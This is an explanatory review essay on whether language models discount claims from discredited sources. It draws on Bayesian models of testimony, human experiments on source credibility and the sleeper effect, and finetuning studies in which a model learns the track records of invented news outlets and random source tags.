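# Source reputation in language models: do they discount a source that has been discredited?

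## What it means for a language model to keep track of a source

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. It learns nearly everything it can state about the world from documents that people wrote, some of whom were careless, mistaken or lying. Researchers who work on source reputation study whether a model allows for this, and in particular whether it discounts a source with a history of falsehoods. Discounting means giving a claim less weight because of who makes it. The source can be a website, a publisher, an author or a speaker. In laboratory experiments, an arbitrary string of letters often stands for the source.

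Suppose a health website publishes ten claims. A language model trains on all ten articles, and later on reports in which fact-checkers show that six of the claims are false. Nobody has checked the other four, one of which is that tea made from marrowleaf, a herb invented for this example, lowers blood pressure. The site then publishes an eleventh claim, that a zinc spray prevents hay fever. How much credence should the model now give to the claims about the tea and the spray?

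A sensible human reader would trust both claims less than before, without concluding that either is false. Even sites that get most things wrong publish some true claims, and the fact-checkers may have checked the most dubious articles first. In the Bayesian account of trust, probability theory determines how much trust the site should lose.

Rejecting the six exposed claims is weak evidence that a model keeps track of the source, because it may simply have learned six corrections from the reports, as it learns any other facts. The unchecked claims and the zinc spray test whether the errors lead the model to discount the site's other claims. The tea is an old claim, which the model had already learned when the site turned out to be unreliable, while the spray is a new claim that it encounters afterwards. Ordinary training mixes the documents together, which makes the distinction between old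 and new claims less clear, so experimenters who want to study it have to control the order, usually by training in stages.

### How a model learns from text

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the phrase "New Orleans is in" to explain the basic operation of a language model. The model splits the phrase into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might follow. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write longer text, the model selects a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

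The calculation runs through a network of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. To set the weights, the training program gives the model the start of a passage, compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable next time.

Developers train a language model in two main stages, both of which change its weights. The first and longer stage, pretraining, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The second stage, finetuning, uses a smaller, chosen set of material, for instance to improve the model's performance in one field or to turn it into a chat assistant.

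A prompt, the text a user gives the trained model, doesn't change the model's weights. The model can use whatever is in the prompt, but the next conversation starts from the same state. Using information from the prompt is called in-context learning. Some products keep notes from earlier conversations, but they use them by putting them back into the prompt.

Out-of-context learning is when a model uses information from training documents that are not in its prompt. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, illustrate it with an invented company. One finetuning document states that Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and another that Pangolin answers in German. They then ask the model how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German, so a model that replies in German must be using what it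 learned from both documents. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses the related term "out-of-context reasoning" more narrowly, for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning and none of the steps appear in its context.

If a user pastes the health website's ten articles and the fact-checks into a prompt, each claim appears with the site's name, and the model can consult all of the text while answering. If the model was instead trained on these documents, it can no longer consult them and has only their effect on its weights.

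### What the training objective rewards

During pretraining, the penalty on each prediction is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Suppose ten documents about marrowleaf tea are alike except that six continue with "lowers blood pressure" and four with "has no effect". If the model gives the first continuation the probability *q* and the second 1 − *q*, its average penalty is −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* is 0.6. The best prediction therefore matches how often people write each claim, whether or not the tea lowers blood pressure.

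Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, uses the same reasoning to set a baseline. If a collection of texts gives every mathematics problem once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, a model that merely reproduces frequencies will split its probability evenly between them. Haphazard errors are plausibly harder to predict than truths, so a model may favor the right answer over them. But an error that follows from one consistent false rule can be as predictable as the truth, and then the training objective does not obviously favor the correct answer. Krestnikov presents this idea as motivation for the experiments, not as an established mechanism.

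*TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of test questions about popular misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that the training objective encourages. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, gives the example of the belief that cracking one's knuckles leads to arthritis. A model trained to continue human text is rewarded for learning that belief because people write it.

When an article on the website opens with the site's name and the words "marrowleaf tea", the model is also penalized least for predicting the words that follow in the article. A model that predicted "has no known effect" instead might be closer to the truth, but it would be penalized more.

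A language model may track truth even if its training objective is indifferent to truth, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a system's goal is different from the means by which it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in some domains because it helps them reproduce. Something similar may hold for knowledge about sources. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that training text comes from writers with very different beliefs, such as the CDC, the American public health agency, on the safety of COVID vaccines, and InfoWars, a conspiracy site, on the cancers that the vaccines supposedly cause. A model that has identified which kind of writer produced a text can predict the rest of it better, so training it to predict text can reward it for learning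 which sources tend to be wrong.

### Recognising, discounting and revising

Knowing who tends to be wrong is only part of what the human reader does with the health website. Three abilities are involved:

- recognising that the site is unreliable;
- discounting its new claims, such as the zinc spray;
- revising the old claims already learned from it, such as the tea.

A model could be able to recognise a discredited source but have neither of the other two abilities. If asked whether the site is trustworthy, it might say no and list the six exposed claims, yet recommend marrowleaf tea when asked in a fresh conversation what to drink for high blood pressure. After finetuning on the eleventh article, it might start to recommend the zinc spray as well. The way the model learned doesn't rule this out, because it could predict the article about the tea by learning either that the site claims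 marrowleaf lowers blood pressure or that marrowleaf does lower it. If it learns the second, it can identify the site as untrustworthy and still state the site's claims as fact.

A model can fail to discount an unreliable source even when the source is named. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question with a numerical answer, tell it that a named source gives a different figure, and ask again. A model shows what they call source discernment if its answer moves further for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. Separately asking the model to rate the source helps locate the fault, because a model with poor source discernment may have misjudged the source, or may have judged it correctly and then ignored that judgement. In the second case, teaching it more about which websites are unreliable would help little.

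Discounting during training would mean that the eleventh article changes the model's later answers about hay fever less than the same article from a better publisher would. This could happen without anyone programming it in, possibly through implicit meta-learning, in which ordinary training changes how much a model learns from later documents of a given kind.

Revising looks like the hardest of the three, at least when the claims came from training. Training on the fact-checkers' reports makes their wording more probable, but the reports never mention marrowleaf. For the tea to lose credibility too, the effect would have to spread through the model's connection between the tea and the site, which may be weak or missing. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of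 what they learned in pretraining. People have a similar problem. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) explains that psychologists distinguish item memory, remembering that one has come across something, from source memory, remembering where and when. Someone who recalls hearing that marrowleaf is good for the heart, but not where, can't apply a warning about the website.

A model can get around this without any change to its weights. If it writes out its reasoning before it answers, it might recall that the claim about the tea came from the site and that the site was discredited, and hedge its advice accordingly. For the person asking, this is as good as a change in the weights, but it still requires the model to be able to say where the claim came from.

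### How researchers measure belief

All of this assumes that we can find out what a model believes, but philosophers dispute whether models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the easiest argument that they do, which is that models evidently know that Paris is the capital of France, and to know something is to believe it. Sceptics reply that a program that only predicts sequences doesn't really know anything. Experimenters mostly avoid the dispute by defining belief in terms of behaviour. When Sutradhar and Roger (2026) write in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that a model believes something, they mean that "it behaves as if it does".

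The obvious way to test whether a model believes a claim is to ask it directly, for example whether marrowleaf tea lowers blood pressure. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a definition under which a model believes a claim if, when asked directly, it consistently affirms the claim or gives answers in keeping with it. But a direct question may closely resemble a sentence in the training text, and a model can complete that sentence without using the claim for anything else.

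Indirect questions test whether a model treats a claim as true by asking about its consequences. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in their 2024 paper *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, say that a model internalizes a training document to the extent that it treats the content as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that has internalized the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome will send a tourist looking for the tower to Rome.

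Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a fuller set of such tests for synthetic document finetuning, which tries to make a model believe a chosen claim by finetuning it on many generated documents that assume the claim is true. One of their false claims is that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the right figure is 350°F. They ask the model to write code for a smart oven, to say what safety rules a commercial bakery needs, and to estimate roughly what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment (hotter ovens wear out sooner). A model that believes the claim should answer differently, even though none of the prompts states it.

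Other tests pressure the model to reconsider. Slocum and colleagues tell the model that its finetuning contained something false and that it should answer from common sense, or they have a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Sutradhar and Roger ask questions that presuppose the opposite of the claim, so the model has to contradict the user to maintain it. They also have the user ask whether the model is sure and then say that authoritative sources disagree. These tests need care in research on sources, because a model that drops a claim under pressure may be giving way to the user rather than doubting the website.

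The wording of an answer matters too. Sutradhar and Roger supply false facts in the prompt and want the model to adopt them, so they count it as a failure when the model attributes a fact to the prompt instead of asserting it. In the health website example, attribution would count as a success, because a careful reader would say something like "One website claims that marrowleaf tea lowers blood pressure."

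Some researchers look inside the model instead. They train a probe, a small separate program meant to detect from the model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein favour this approach and propose four standards for what a probe finds. It should be accurate on settled facts, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in generating text. Accuracy alone is too weak a standard because other properties correlate with truth in any practical set of test sentences. For example, a probe might be detecting whether most Westerners believe a statement. Coherence alone is also too weak, because what most Westerners believe is fairly coherent.

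A single right answer is weak evidence that a model has discounted a source. Suppose that after the fact-checks the model replies that there is no good evidence for marrowleaf tea. It may have revised the claim, but it may also never have learned it, or it may answer cautiously about every herbal remedy. To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs to know how the model answered before it was exposed to the fact-checks, and how it answers about a similar claim from a publisher with a clean record. Different tests can also disagree. Slocum and colleagues describe a model finetuned on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

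A model's answer doesn't show how firmly the model holds it, even if the answer holds up in every test. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer who starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, should expect heads next with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in two tosses gives 0.5, and so do twenty heads in forty. After one more head, the first estimate rises to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. Similarly, two models might both give the marrowleaf claim even odds, one because it has weighed a good deal of evidence and the other because it has hardly any. Giving both models the same new study of the tea might reveal which is which, but asking them again won't.

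## How trust in a source should change after a false claim, and how people's trust does change

Unlike someone estimating a coin's bias, a reader of the health website has two unknowns: whether marrowleaf tea lowers blood pressure and whether the site is trustworthy. Every claim on the site is evidence about both, and Bayesian models of testimony (learning from what other people say) estimate both together.

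### One falsehood, then another

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model that the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann published in 2003. In this model, a reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable source chooses what to say as if by flipping a coin. The hearer doesn't know which kind of source she has. She starts with one probability that the source is reliable and another that the claim is true, and she updates both by Bayes' rule when she hears the claim.

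If reliable sources never erred, a single proven falsehood would settle that a source was unreliable. Real sources make mistakes, so suppose instead that reliable ones are right 95% of the time and unreliable ones 50%. Claims are yes-or-no, and before anyone speaks, yes and no are equally likely. A reader thinks a new health site is reliable with probability 0.8. The chance that its next claim is true is then

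0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

Because yes and no started out equally likely, 0.86 is also how strongly she should believe the claim.

Now one of the site's claims turns out to be false. Reliable sources produce a falsehood 5% of the time and unreliable ones 50%, so the probability that the site is reliable falls to

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29.

When the probability that the source is reliable falls to 0.29, the chance that its next claim is true falls to 0.29 × 0.95 + 0.71 × 0.5, or about 0.63. After a second false claim, the probability that the source is reliable is 0.04 and the chance that its next claim is true is 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

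So a rational reader discounts a source by degrees, though steeply, and trust recovers more slowly than it falls. The site began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of being reliable. Each exposed falsehood divides those odds by ten, because a claim is false with probability 0.5 if the site is unreliable and 0.05 if it is reliable. Each claim that checks out multiplies the odds by only 1.9 (0.95 against 0.5), so it takes four confirmed claims to make up for one false one.

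How much one false claim should lower trust in a source depends on how often reliable sources make errors. If reliable sources were right only 80% of the time, as reporters on a breaking story might be, the same false claim would lower the source's expected accuracy only from 0.74 to 0.68.

The calculation does not depend on when the reader saw a claim. If the site is her only evidence for its claim about the tea, her confidence in that claim should drop from 0.86 to 0.63 when she learns of the first falsehood. She should have the same confidence, 0.63, in the claim about the zinc spray, which she reads afterwards. If she has other evidence for the tea claim, such as a clinical trial, her confidence in it should drop less.

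A reader should give no weight to a source whose accuracy has fallen to 0.5, rather than disbelieve it. She should return to what she would have thought of marrowleaf tea had she never seen the article. That is an even chance in the example, but it would probably be a good deal lower for a real herbal remedy.

### Sources that are worse than useless

A later model by Olsson and Angere allows for sources that are wrong more often than right. Collins and colleagues, including Olsson, call such sources anti-reliable. In their example, a used-car dealer says that one of two cars is better. A buyer who considers the dealer anti-reliable should prefer the other car.

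The worked example changes if some unreliable sources mislead instead of flipping coins. The site is still reliable with probability 0.8, but there is a 0.1 chance that it is a coin-flipper and a 0.1 chance that it is a misleading source, right only one time in ten. Its expected accuracy starts at 0.82 and falls to 0.40 after one exposed falsehood and 0.21 after two. The reader should then bet nearly four to one against anything the site says, whereas with coin-flippers as the worst case, she should only ignore it after two falsehoods. Whether she should ignore a bad source or believe the opposite therefore depends on how likely she thought it, before any errors came to light, that a site of this kind would mislead her.

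*Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's terms for two kinds of bad source, bullshitters and liars. Bullshit is noise, so a listener can safely ignore it. Lies carry information, because a liar has to know something about the truth to avoid it. But a listener can only learn the truth by reversing a lie when there are two options. If a liar recommends zinc for hay fever, any other remedy could still be the right one.

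When a source leans to one side, the weight of a claim also depends on which side it favors. An endorsement of a Democrat is more informative from a Republican newspaper than from a left-leaning one.

A site that is wrong about herbal medicine may still be reliable about train times, so an error in one subject may not justify equal distrust in another. If there is an even chance that one trait, such as carelessness, governs the site's accuracy in both subjects, and an even chance that its accuracy in one is unrelated to its accuracy in the other, one medical falsehood should lower its expected accuracy on trains from 0.86 to about 0.74. If the trait certainly governed both, the expected accuracy should fall to 0.63. The reason for the error also matters, because dishonesty plausibly carries over between subjects more than ignorance does.

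People seem to care why a source made a false claim, but not consistently. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Barnes and others on misleading claims by scientists. Attacks on a scientist's honesty, for instance over fabricated data, reduced belief in the claims as much as direct rebuttals did, whereas attacks on the scientist's competence had no effect. *The Curious Case of Courtroom Liars' Credibility* (Lassetter, Tenney and colleagues, 2021) found something like the reverse. In a courtroom setting, people rated witnesses who had lied as more credible than witnesses who had mixed up their facts. Perhaps they reasoned that a liar at least knows what happened, though the effect may not extend far beyond the courtroom.

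### Losing trust before anyone has checked

In both Bayesian models, a source can lose trust merely by saying something implausible. In the simpler version of the example, suppose the site asserts something that the reader thinks is only 10% likely. A reliable site would assert it with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14, and a coin-flipping site with probability 0.5. Hearing the claim lowers the reader's probability that the site is reliable from 0.8 to 0.53. Her probability that the claim is true still rises, from 0.10 to 0.41, because the site is more likely to assert the claim if it is true than if it is false. A claim that she already thought 90% likely would raise her trust in the site to 0.87.

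Collins and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. Their participants read short scenarios in which, for example, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommends a remedy for a severe cough. The remedy was either drinking plenty of fluids, which participants expected, or valium, which they didn't. Among 131 people, recruited largely through Lund University, an unexpected claim lowered the source's rated reliability by 1.12 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and an expected one raised it by 0.45. In a second sample of 79 online workers, expected claims raised the rating by a similar amount (0.51), but unexpected ones lowered it by only 0.2, too little to distinguish from no effect.

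In another of their experiments, 416 people read scenarios with no mention of reliability. In one, Michael told someone about the cough remedy and later told them that a new medicine, Fluentem, could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Participants rated only the second claim. Across such scenarios, they found it 0.64 points more convincing after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. People evidently carry an impression of a source from one claim to the next without prompting, even when nobody has shown the first claim to be false. But the effect is small, and neither group differed decisively from people who read only the second claim.

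In two experiments, *Effects of a Proven Error on Evaluations of Witness Testimony* found that one demonstrably wrong detail made observers doubt the rest of a witness's account. Some evidence suggested that this doubt was stronger when the wrong detail mattered less to the case.

Collins and colleagues also report signs that people treat some sources as anti-reliable. Participants rated a claim before and after learning who had made it. Reliable sources raised belief by 1.84 points in one sample and 2.23 in another, while unreliable ones lowered it by 0.72 and 1.73. A source that is right no more often than a coin flip should have left belief unchanged. However, participants may have assumed at first that the unattributed claim came from an ordinary, fairly trustworthy person. In that case, belief would fall when they learned that the speaker was a drug addict, even if they thought his opinion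 was merely uninformative.

### Ignoring a worthless source is hard

Schulz and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the sources. Participants played citizens of an alien planet and judged whether a blue or a green policy was better. In each round, a news station showed them the endorsements of five experts. Each expert backed the better policy with probability 0.75 at the helpful station, 0.5 at the random station and 0.25 at the opposite station. If four experts back blue and one backs green, a viewer who knows which station it is should be 96% sure that blue is better if it is the helpful station, 50% if it is the random one and 4% if it is the opposite one.

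Nobody told the participants which station was which. In the first experiment, 123 people spent 28 rounds with each station and saw the right answer after every round. They learned to follow the helpful station's advice and to reverse the opposite station's advice. They gave much less weight to the random station's advice, but on average they still leaned slightly towards it.

In the second experiment, 111 people never saw the right answer. Instead, after each report they saw a second panel of experts, each of whom was right 75% of the time. They now gave the random station clearly more than zero weight, and they reversed the opposite station's advice only weakly. They did worse than chance in the first half of their rounds with the opposite station because they believed it. People seem to begin by trusting a new source somewhat. The Bayesian model that best fitted the first experiment had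 a starting estimate that a new station's experts would be right about 60% of the time.

Participants had even more trouble with slanted stations. Experts at a fourth station endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better, but split evenly when green was better. If three out of five endorsements from such a station are for blue, that is evidence for green, and a viewer should be only 19% sure that blue is better. Participants in the first experiment were close to 50% sure, and those in the second barely noticed the slant.

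Some of the remaining trust in the random station could reflect unfinished learning, since participants had only 28 rounds. Another pair of experiments addressed this by telling people in advance how often each source lied. They used a bandit task, in which participants repeatedly choose between slot machines to learn which pays more often. In each pair of machines, one paid on 75% of plays and the other on 25%. Participants never saw the payouts, but one of three computerised agents told them whether they had won. The three-star agent always told the truth, the two-star agent told it 75% of the time and the one-star agent 50%. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rates before starting, and their bonus depended on what the machines really paid.

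Reports that are false half the time carry no information, so an ideal learner would ignore them. The 204 participants in the main experiment were still slightly influenced by them. After the one-star agent reported a win, they were about five percentage points more likely to choose the same machine again than after it reported a loss. On the scale of the statistical model, the influence of a report was 1.41 for the three-star agent, 0.49 for the two-star agent and 0.25 for the one-star agent. Wins reported by the two lying agents made a machine more attractive to participants, but the losses they reported had no detectable effect.

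This is weaker evidence of gullibility than it may seem. The instructions said that the one-star agent lied half the time, but didn't explain that this made its reports worthless. An earlier experiment with 104 people, who dealt with one pair of machines at a time instead of three, found no learning from the 50% agent. Filtering out a bad source may take attention that people don't always have. People reduce the influence of a source they know to be bad roughly in line with its reliability, rather than discounting everything it says, and they sometimes give weight to a source that deserves none.

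### Going back over old beliefs

Even small children can keep track of who taught them something, at least for a few minutes. By the age of four or five, they prefer to learn words from speakers who have named things correctly, and they excuse a speaker whose mistakes were due to a blindfold. In the first experiment in *Knowing How You Know* (Dautriche, Goupil and colleagues, 2021), 48 two-year-olds watched a woman name familiar objects. Half heard the right names, and the other half heard her call a ball a dog. She then taught all of them names for two unfamiliar toys, "danu" and "modi". When a second speaker asked for one of the toys, children who had heard the first woman name things correctly looked at the right one 54% of the time, and the others 44%. Without any prompt, the figure was about 47%.

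The second experiment, with 51 children, reversed the order. The children learned the new words first and then found out whether the speaker named familiar objects, such as a ball, correctly. The difference remained, at 54% against 47%. It was somewhat smaller than before, but not by enough to show that the order mattered. Dautriche and colleagues conclude that the children re-evaluated the words. This assumes that the children who later heard wrong names had first learned the new words. Other studies make that likely, but Dautriche and colleagues didn't check it.

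*24-Month-Olds' Selective Learning Is Not an All-or-None Phenomenon* raises the possibility that a child remembers that this particular woman called the toy a "danu" without adopting the word as the toy's name.

Ecker and colleagues measured how much a claim still influences adults after its source is discredited. In their first experiment, 292 people read invented news articles. In one, a health researcher says that a blood pressure drug called Cendexyl also treats symptoms of menopause. Some versions of the article added that the claim was false, some that the researcher had hidden funding from the drug's maker, and some both. Readers then answered questions that depended on the claim, such as whether health insurance should cover Cendexyl for menopause. On a scale from 0 to 10, their reliance on the claim averaged 6.87 when the article left it unchallenged and 4.11 when the article omitted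 it. Discrediting the source lowered reliance to 5.17, correcting the claim lowered it to 4.62, and doing both lowered it to 4.17. Discrediting the source alone removed about 60% of the claim's influence.

The second experiment, with 564 people, compared old and new claims. The source was either a person or a media outlet, and the article revealed either a conflict of interest or a history of false and misleading claims. Afterwards participants also rated how much they would believe further claims from the same source on similar subjects.

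| Mean rating, 0 to 10 | Old claim, person | Old claim, outlet | New claims, person | New claims, outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source not discredited | 6.63 | 6.71 | 5.86 | 5.89 |
| Conflict of interest | 5.09 | 5.18 | 4.60 | 4.70 |
| Poor track record | 4.71 | 5.30 | 4.10 | 4.63 |

These figures don't show that belief in an old claim is harder to change than belief in new ones, though one might expect it to be. A poor track record lowered a person's ratings by 1.76 points on new claims and 1.92 on the old one, and an outlet's by 1.26 and 1.41. The comparison is rough because the two measures use different questions. The design may also have made people more likely to revise their belief in the old claim, since the discrediting statements, at least in the first experiment, included an explicit instruction to disregard it.

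Reliance on the old claim still didn't fall to the level of people who had never read it, which was 3.90 for a person and 4.28 for an outlet. The claim kept about 30% of its influence when the source was a person with a bad record, and about 40% when it was an outlet with one. Some remaining influence is defensible, because a bad source can be right. In the worked example, one falsehood should remove only about two-thirds of the site's influence, but two should remove 95%, and a history of false claims suggests more than one. Treating outlets more gently is also partly rational. They publish a great deal, often about events that are still unfolding, so even a good outlet will make errors, and each error should count for less.

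Reputation has less effect in other settings. Ecker and colleagues review one study in which credibility badges on news sites didn't change people's belief in claims from low-quality sources, and another in which making a publisher's name more visible didn't change how accurate its headlines seemed. Ecker's participants, by contrast, read a detailed accusation immediately after the claim, with nothing else to distract them.

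They also answered the questions within minutes, and time may undo some of the revision. In the sleeper effect, a message from a discredited source becomes more persuasive as time passes. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) trace the history of the effect in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*. In a series of experiments that began with Hovland and Weiss in 1951, people read messages from trustworthy or untrustworthy sources and gave their opinions soon afterwards and again later. The trustworthy sources were more persuasive at first, but their influence later faded, while that of the untrustworthy sources held steady or rose slightly. Hovland and Weiss had expected people to forget who the untrustworthy source was, but participants could still identify it when asked. Hovland and Weiss concluded that the link between message and source had weakened, so the topic reminded people of the arguments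 but not of the reason to doubt them.

*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) calls the sleeper effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". In the paper's long series of experiments, the effect appeared mostly when people learned that the source was bad after they had read the message, and seldom when they knew beforehand. The paper proposes that the message and the warning influence people in opposite directions, and that the influence of whichever comes second fades faster. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled the available studies and also found a stronger rise in persuasion over time when the warning came after the message. The rise was also stronger among people with more ability or motivation to think about the message, presumably because they remembered its arguments better.

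The human standard is therefore to partly discount a discredited source's new claims and partly revise belief in its old ones. People can revise old claims as much as they discount new ones when the warning comes within minutes. Revision may be weaker after a longer delay, because people may remember a claim without thinking of its source, but none of these studies followed old and new claims from the same source over weeks.

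## Finetuning experiments in which a source proves right or wrong

The people in Ecker's experiments read in an article that a source was unreliable. The evidence in a language model's training text is often less direct. One document contains a claim, and other documents support or contradict it without mentioning its source. In 2023, two groups of researchers tested whether a model finetuned on such text learns which sources to believe. Both found that it does, at least in simple laboratory settings. But their models are now several generations old, and few experiments have followed up on their work.

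### Two news outlets that disagree

Berglund and colleagues invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. The two outlets described each chatbot differently. TechNews might write that a chatbot answers in German, and BusinessNews that it answers with antonyms. Each description began with the outlet's name. For 40 of the chatbots, the finetuning text also contained descriptions without an outlet's name, which agreed with one outlet or the other. An outlet's reliability was the share of these unattributed descriptions that matched it. If TechNews was 75% reliable, the unattributed descriptions matched TechNews for roughly 30 chatbots and BusinessNews for roughly 10.

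For the other 20 chatbots, the model had only the two conflicting reports. After finetuning GPT-3 (175 billion weights), the experimenters asked it what task each of these 20 chatbots performs. The results are averages over five finetuning runs.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 had evidently learned the outlets' track records from the first 40 chatbots and applied them to the other 20. When the track records were equal, it still leaned slightly towards TechNews, perhaps because a technology outlet sounds better informed about chatbots.

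The 92% need not reflect overconfidence in TechNews, which is right 75% of the time. Someone who believes TechNews is that reliable and has to give a single answer should side with it every time. For the same reason, the scores don't show how strongly the model preferred TechNews. A model that found TechNews's report only slightly more credible could have given the same answers as one that dismissed BusinessNews altogether.

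The model also only had to recall a description in this test, which is much easier than acting on one. In a related experiment without competing outlets, even the smallest models learned to recall what a chatbot does. But GPT-3 responded as the chatbot would, for instance by answering in German, only 17% of the time, even after training on many paraphrases of each description. Berglund and colleagues' early attempts to combine this harder task with unreliable outlets were inconclusive.

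A sceptic could therefore say that GPT-3 had only learned that text without an outlet's name tends to repeat what TechNews writes. The test questions didn't name an outlet either, so GPT-3 could have answered them by continuing this pattern, without treating TechNews's reports as true for any other purpose.

### Tags with good and bad records

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, tested whether a source's record affects what a model infers from a claim, as well as whether the model can repeat it. They gave each of 4,000 famous people from a database an alias, a random string of five characters. In the finetuning text, question-answer pairs gave facts about the person behind an alias, such as occupation, nationality and century of birth, and definitions stated who the person was.

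Each definition began with one of two source tags, both random strings of six characters. Because the tags were random, the model could not have already associated either one with reliability. In the first stage of finetuning, definitions with one tag (the "good tag") always agreed with the question-answer pairs, and definitions with the other (the "bad tag") always contradicted them. The table gives an example of each kind of definition, with invented strings.

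| Stage and tag | Definition | Facts in the question-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, good tag | mzkwpt abfno Cleopatra | abfno was a woman born in the 1st century BC |
| First stage, bad tag | rvdoqh jtlye Socrates | jtlye was British and lived in the 19th century |
| Second stage, good tag | mzkwpt wqsei Charles Darwin | none |
| Second stage, bad tag | rvdoqh pkuva Marie Curie | none |

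No document labels a tag as reliable or unreliable, and the definitions and the question-answer pairs are in separate documents. To learn that rvdoqh is unreliable, the model has to connect three things: the definition of jtlye as Socrates, another document in which jtlye is a 19th-century Briton, and the fact, learned in pretraining, that Socrates was an ancient Greek. The main experiments used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights and trained it for 20 passes through the first-stage documents.

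In the second stage, the experimenters trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no question-answer pairs about them. They then asked it about these aliases, such as what pkuva did or where pkuva lived. They scored an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition, regardless of the definition's tag. The only systematic difference between these definitions was their tags, so any consistent difference in scores had to come from what the model had learned about the tags in the first stage.

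The model scored higher on aliases defined with the good tag. It was more likely to answer as if wqsei was Darwin than as if pkuva was Curie. The gap was wider when the experimenters asked directly for the person's name, a type of question absent from the finetuning text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but statistically significant. The main results cover 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases.

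The model had learned to predict the wording of the definitions about equally well for both tags, so the gap can't be due to a failure to memorise the definitions marked with the bad tag. Instead, the model made less use of their content, much as a person can remember a claim from a website without believing it.

The second stage had no question-answer pairs about the new aliases, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The first stage had taught the model how to learn from later documents, an effect now called implicit meta-learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues originally called it "meta-out-of-context learning", but many readers found that term confusing, so they renamed it in the revised version of the paper, which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2024.

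An ideal reader would have distinguished far more sharply between the tags than the model did. The bad tag had been wrong about all of its roughly 1,000 people in the first stage. By the earlier formula for a coin of unknown bias, its next definition has a 1 in 1,002 chance of being right, compared with 99.9% for the good tag's. The reader should therefore be almost certain that pkuva is *not* Marie Curie. The small difference the model showed is a weak response to that record, although the comparison is a little unfair to the model. A test score is not a degree of belief, and a model that fails to learn some of the good tag's definitions has less room to show a gap.

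The first-stage results support the same conclusion. The model answered new questions slightly less accurately for aliases with a false definition than for aliases with no definition. It had absorbed some of the content of the definitions marked with the bad tag, even though five question-answer pairs about each person contradicted them.

### How robust the effect is

Most real sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also made the tags less reliable indicators of whether a definition was true. When half the definitions with each tag were true, the model ignored the tags and absorbed definitions only according to whether the question-answer pairs supported them. As the tags became more reliable indicators, the difference in how much the model absorbed definitions with different tags grew. A rational reader would behave in roughly the same way, but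 with a larger difference between the tags.

The effect also appeared with a second dataset, on books, films and other creative works. It was smaller there on ordinary questions, probably because the material was harder. The larger GPT-Neo models showed the effect on famous people, but only the largest showed it on creative works. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, also showed it on famous people.

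It is unclear whether the result replicates in T5, a model with a different architecture. The paper's main text describes it as a successful replication, but in one version of the experiment T5's accuracy was falling while the gap appeared, and the two-stage version on creative works seems to show no effect.

The effect does not depend on a model having learned from human writing that some sources deserve more trust than others, and applying this to the tags. The researchers also found it in a small model they trained from scratch on number puzzles. Each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and the questions asked whether that number was in a list of eight. The effect was weak but clear over 50 runs. It also appeared in an image-recognition network that had never processed any text, with a pattern of pixels as the tag.

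In the number puzzles, correct definitions stopped making any difference when the model had more than 12 training questions per alias. By then it could answer new questions almost perfectly, so learning which tag to rely on presumably would not have improved its answers. The effect also depended on the wording of the definitions. With famous people, it appeared reliably only when the person's name came last.

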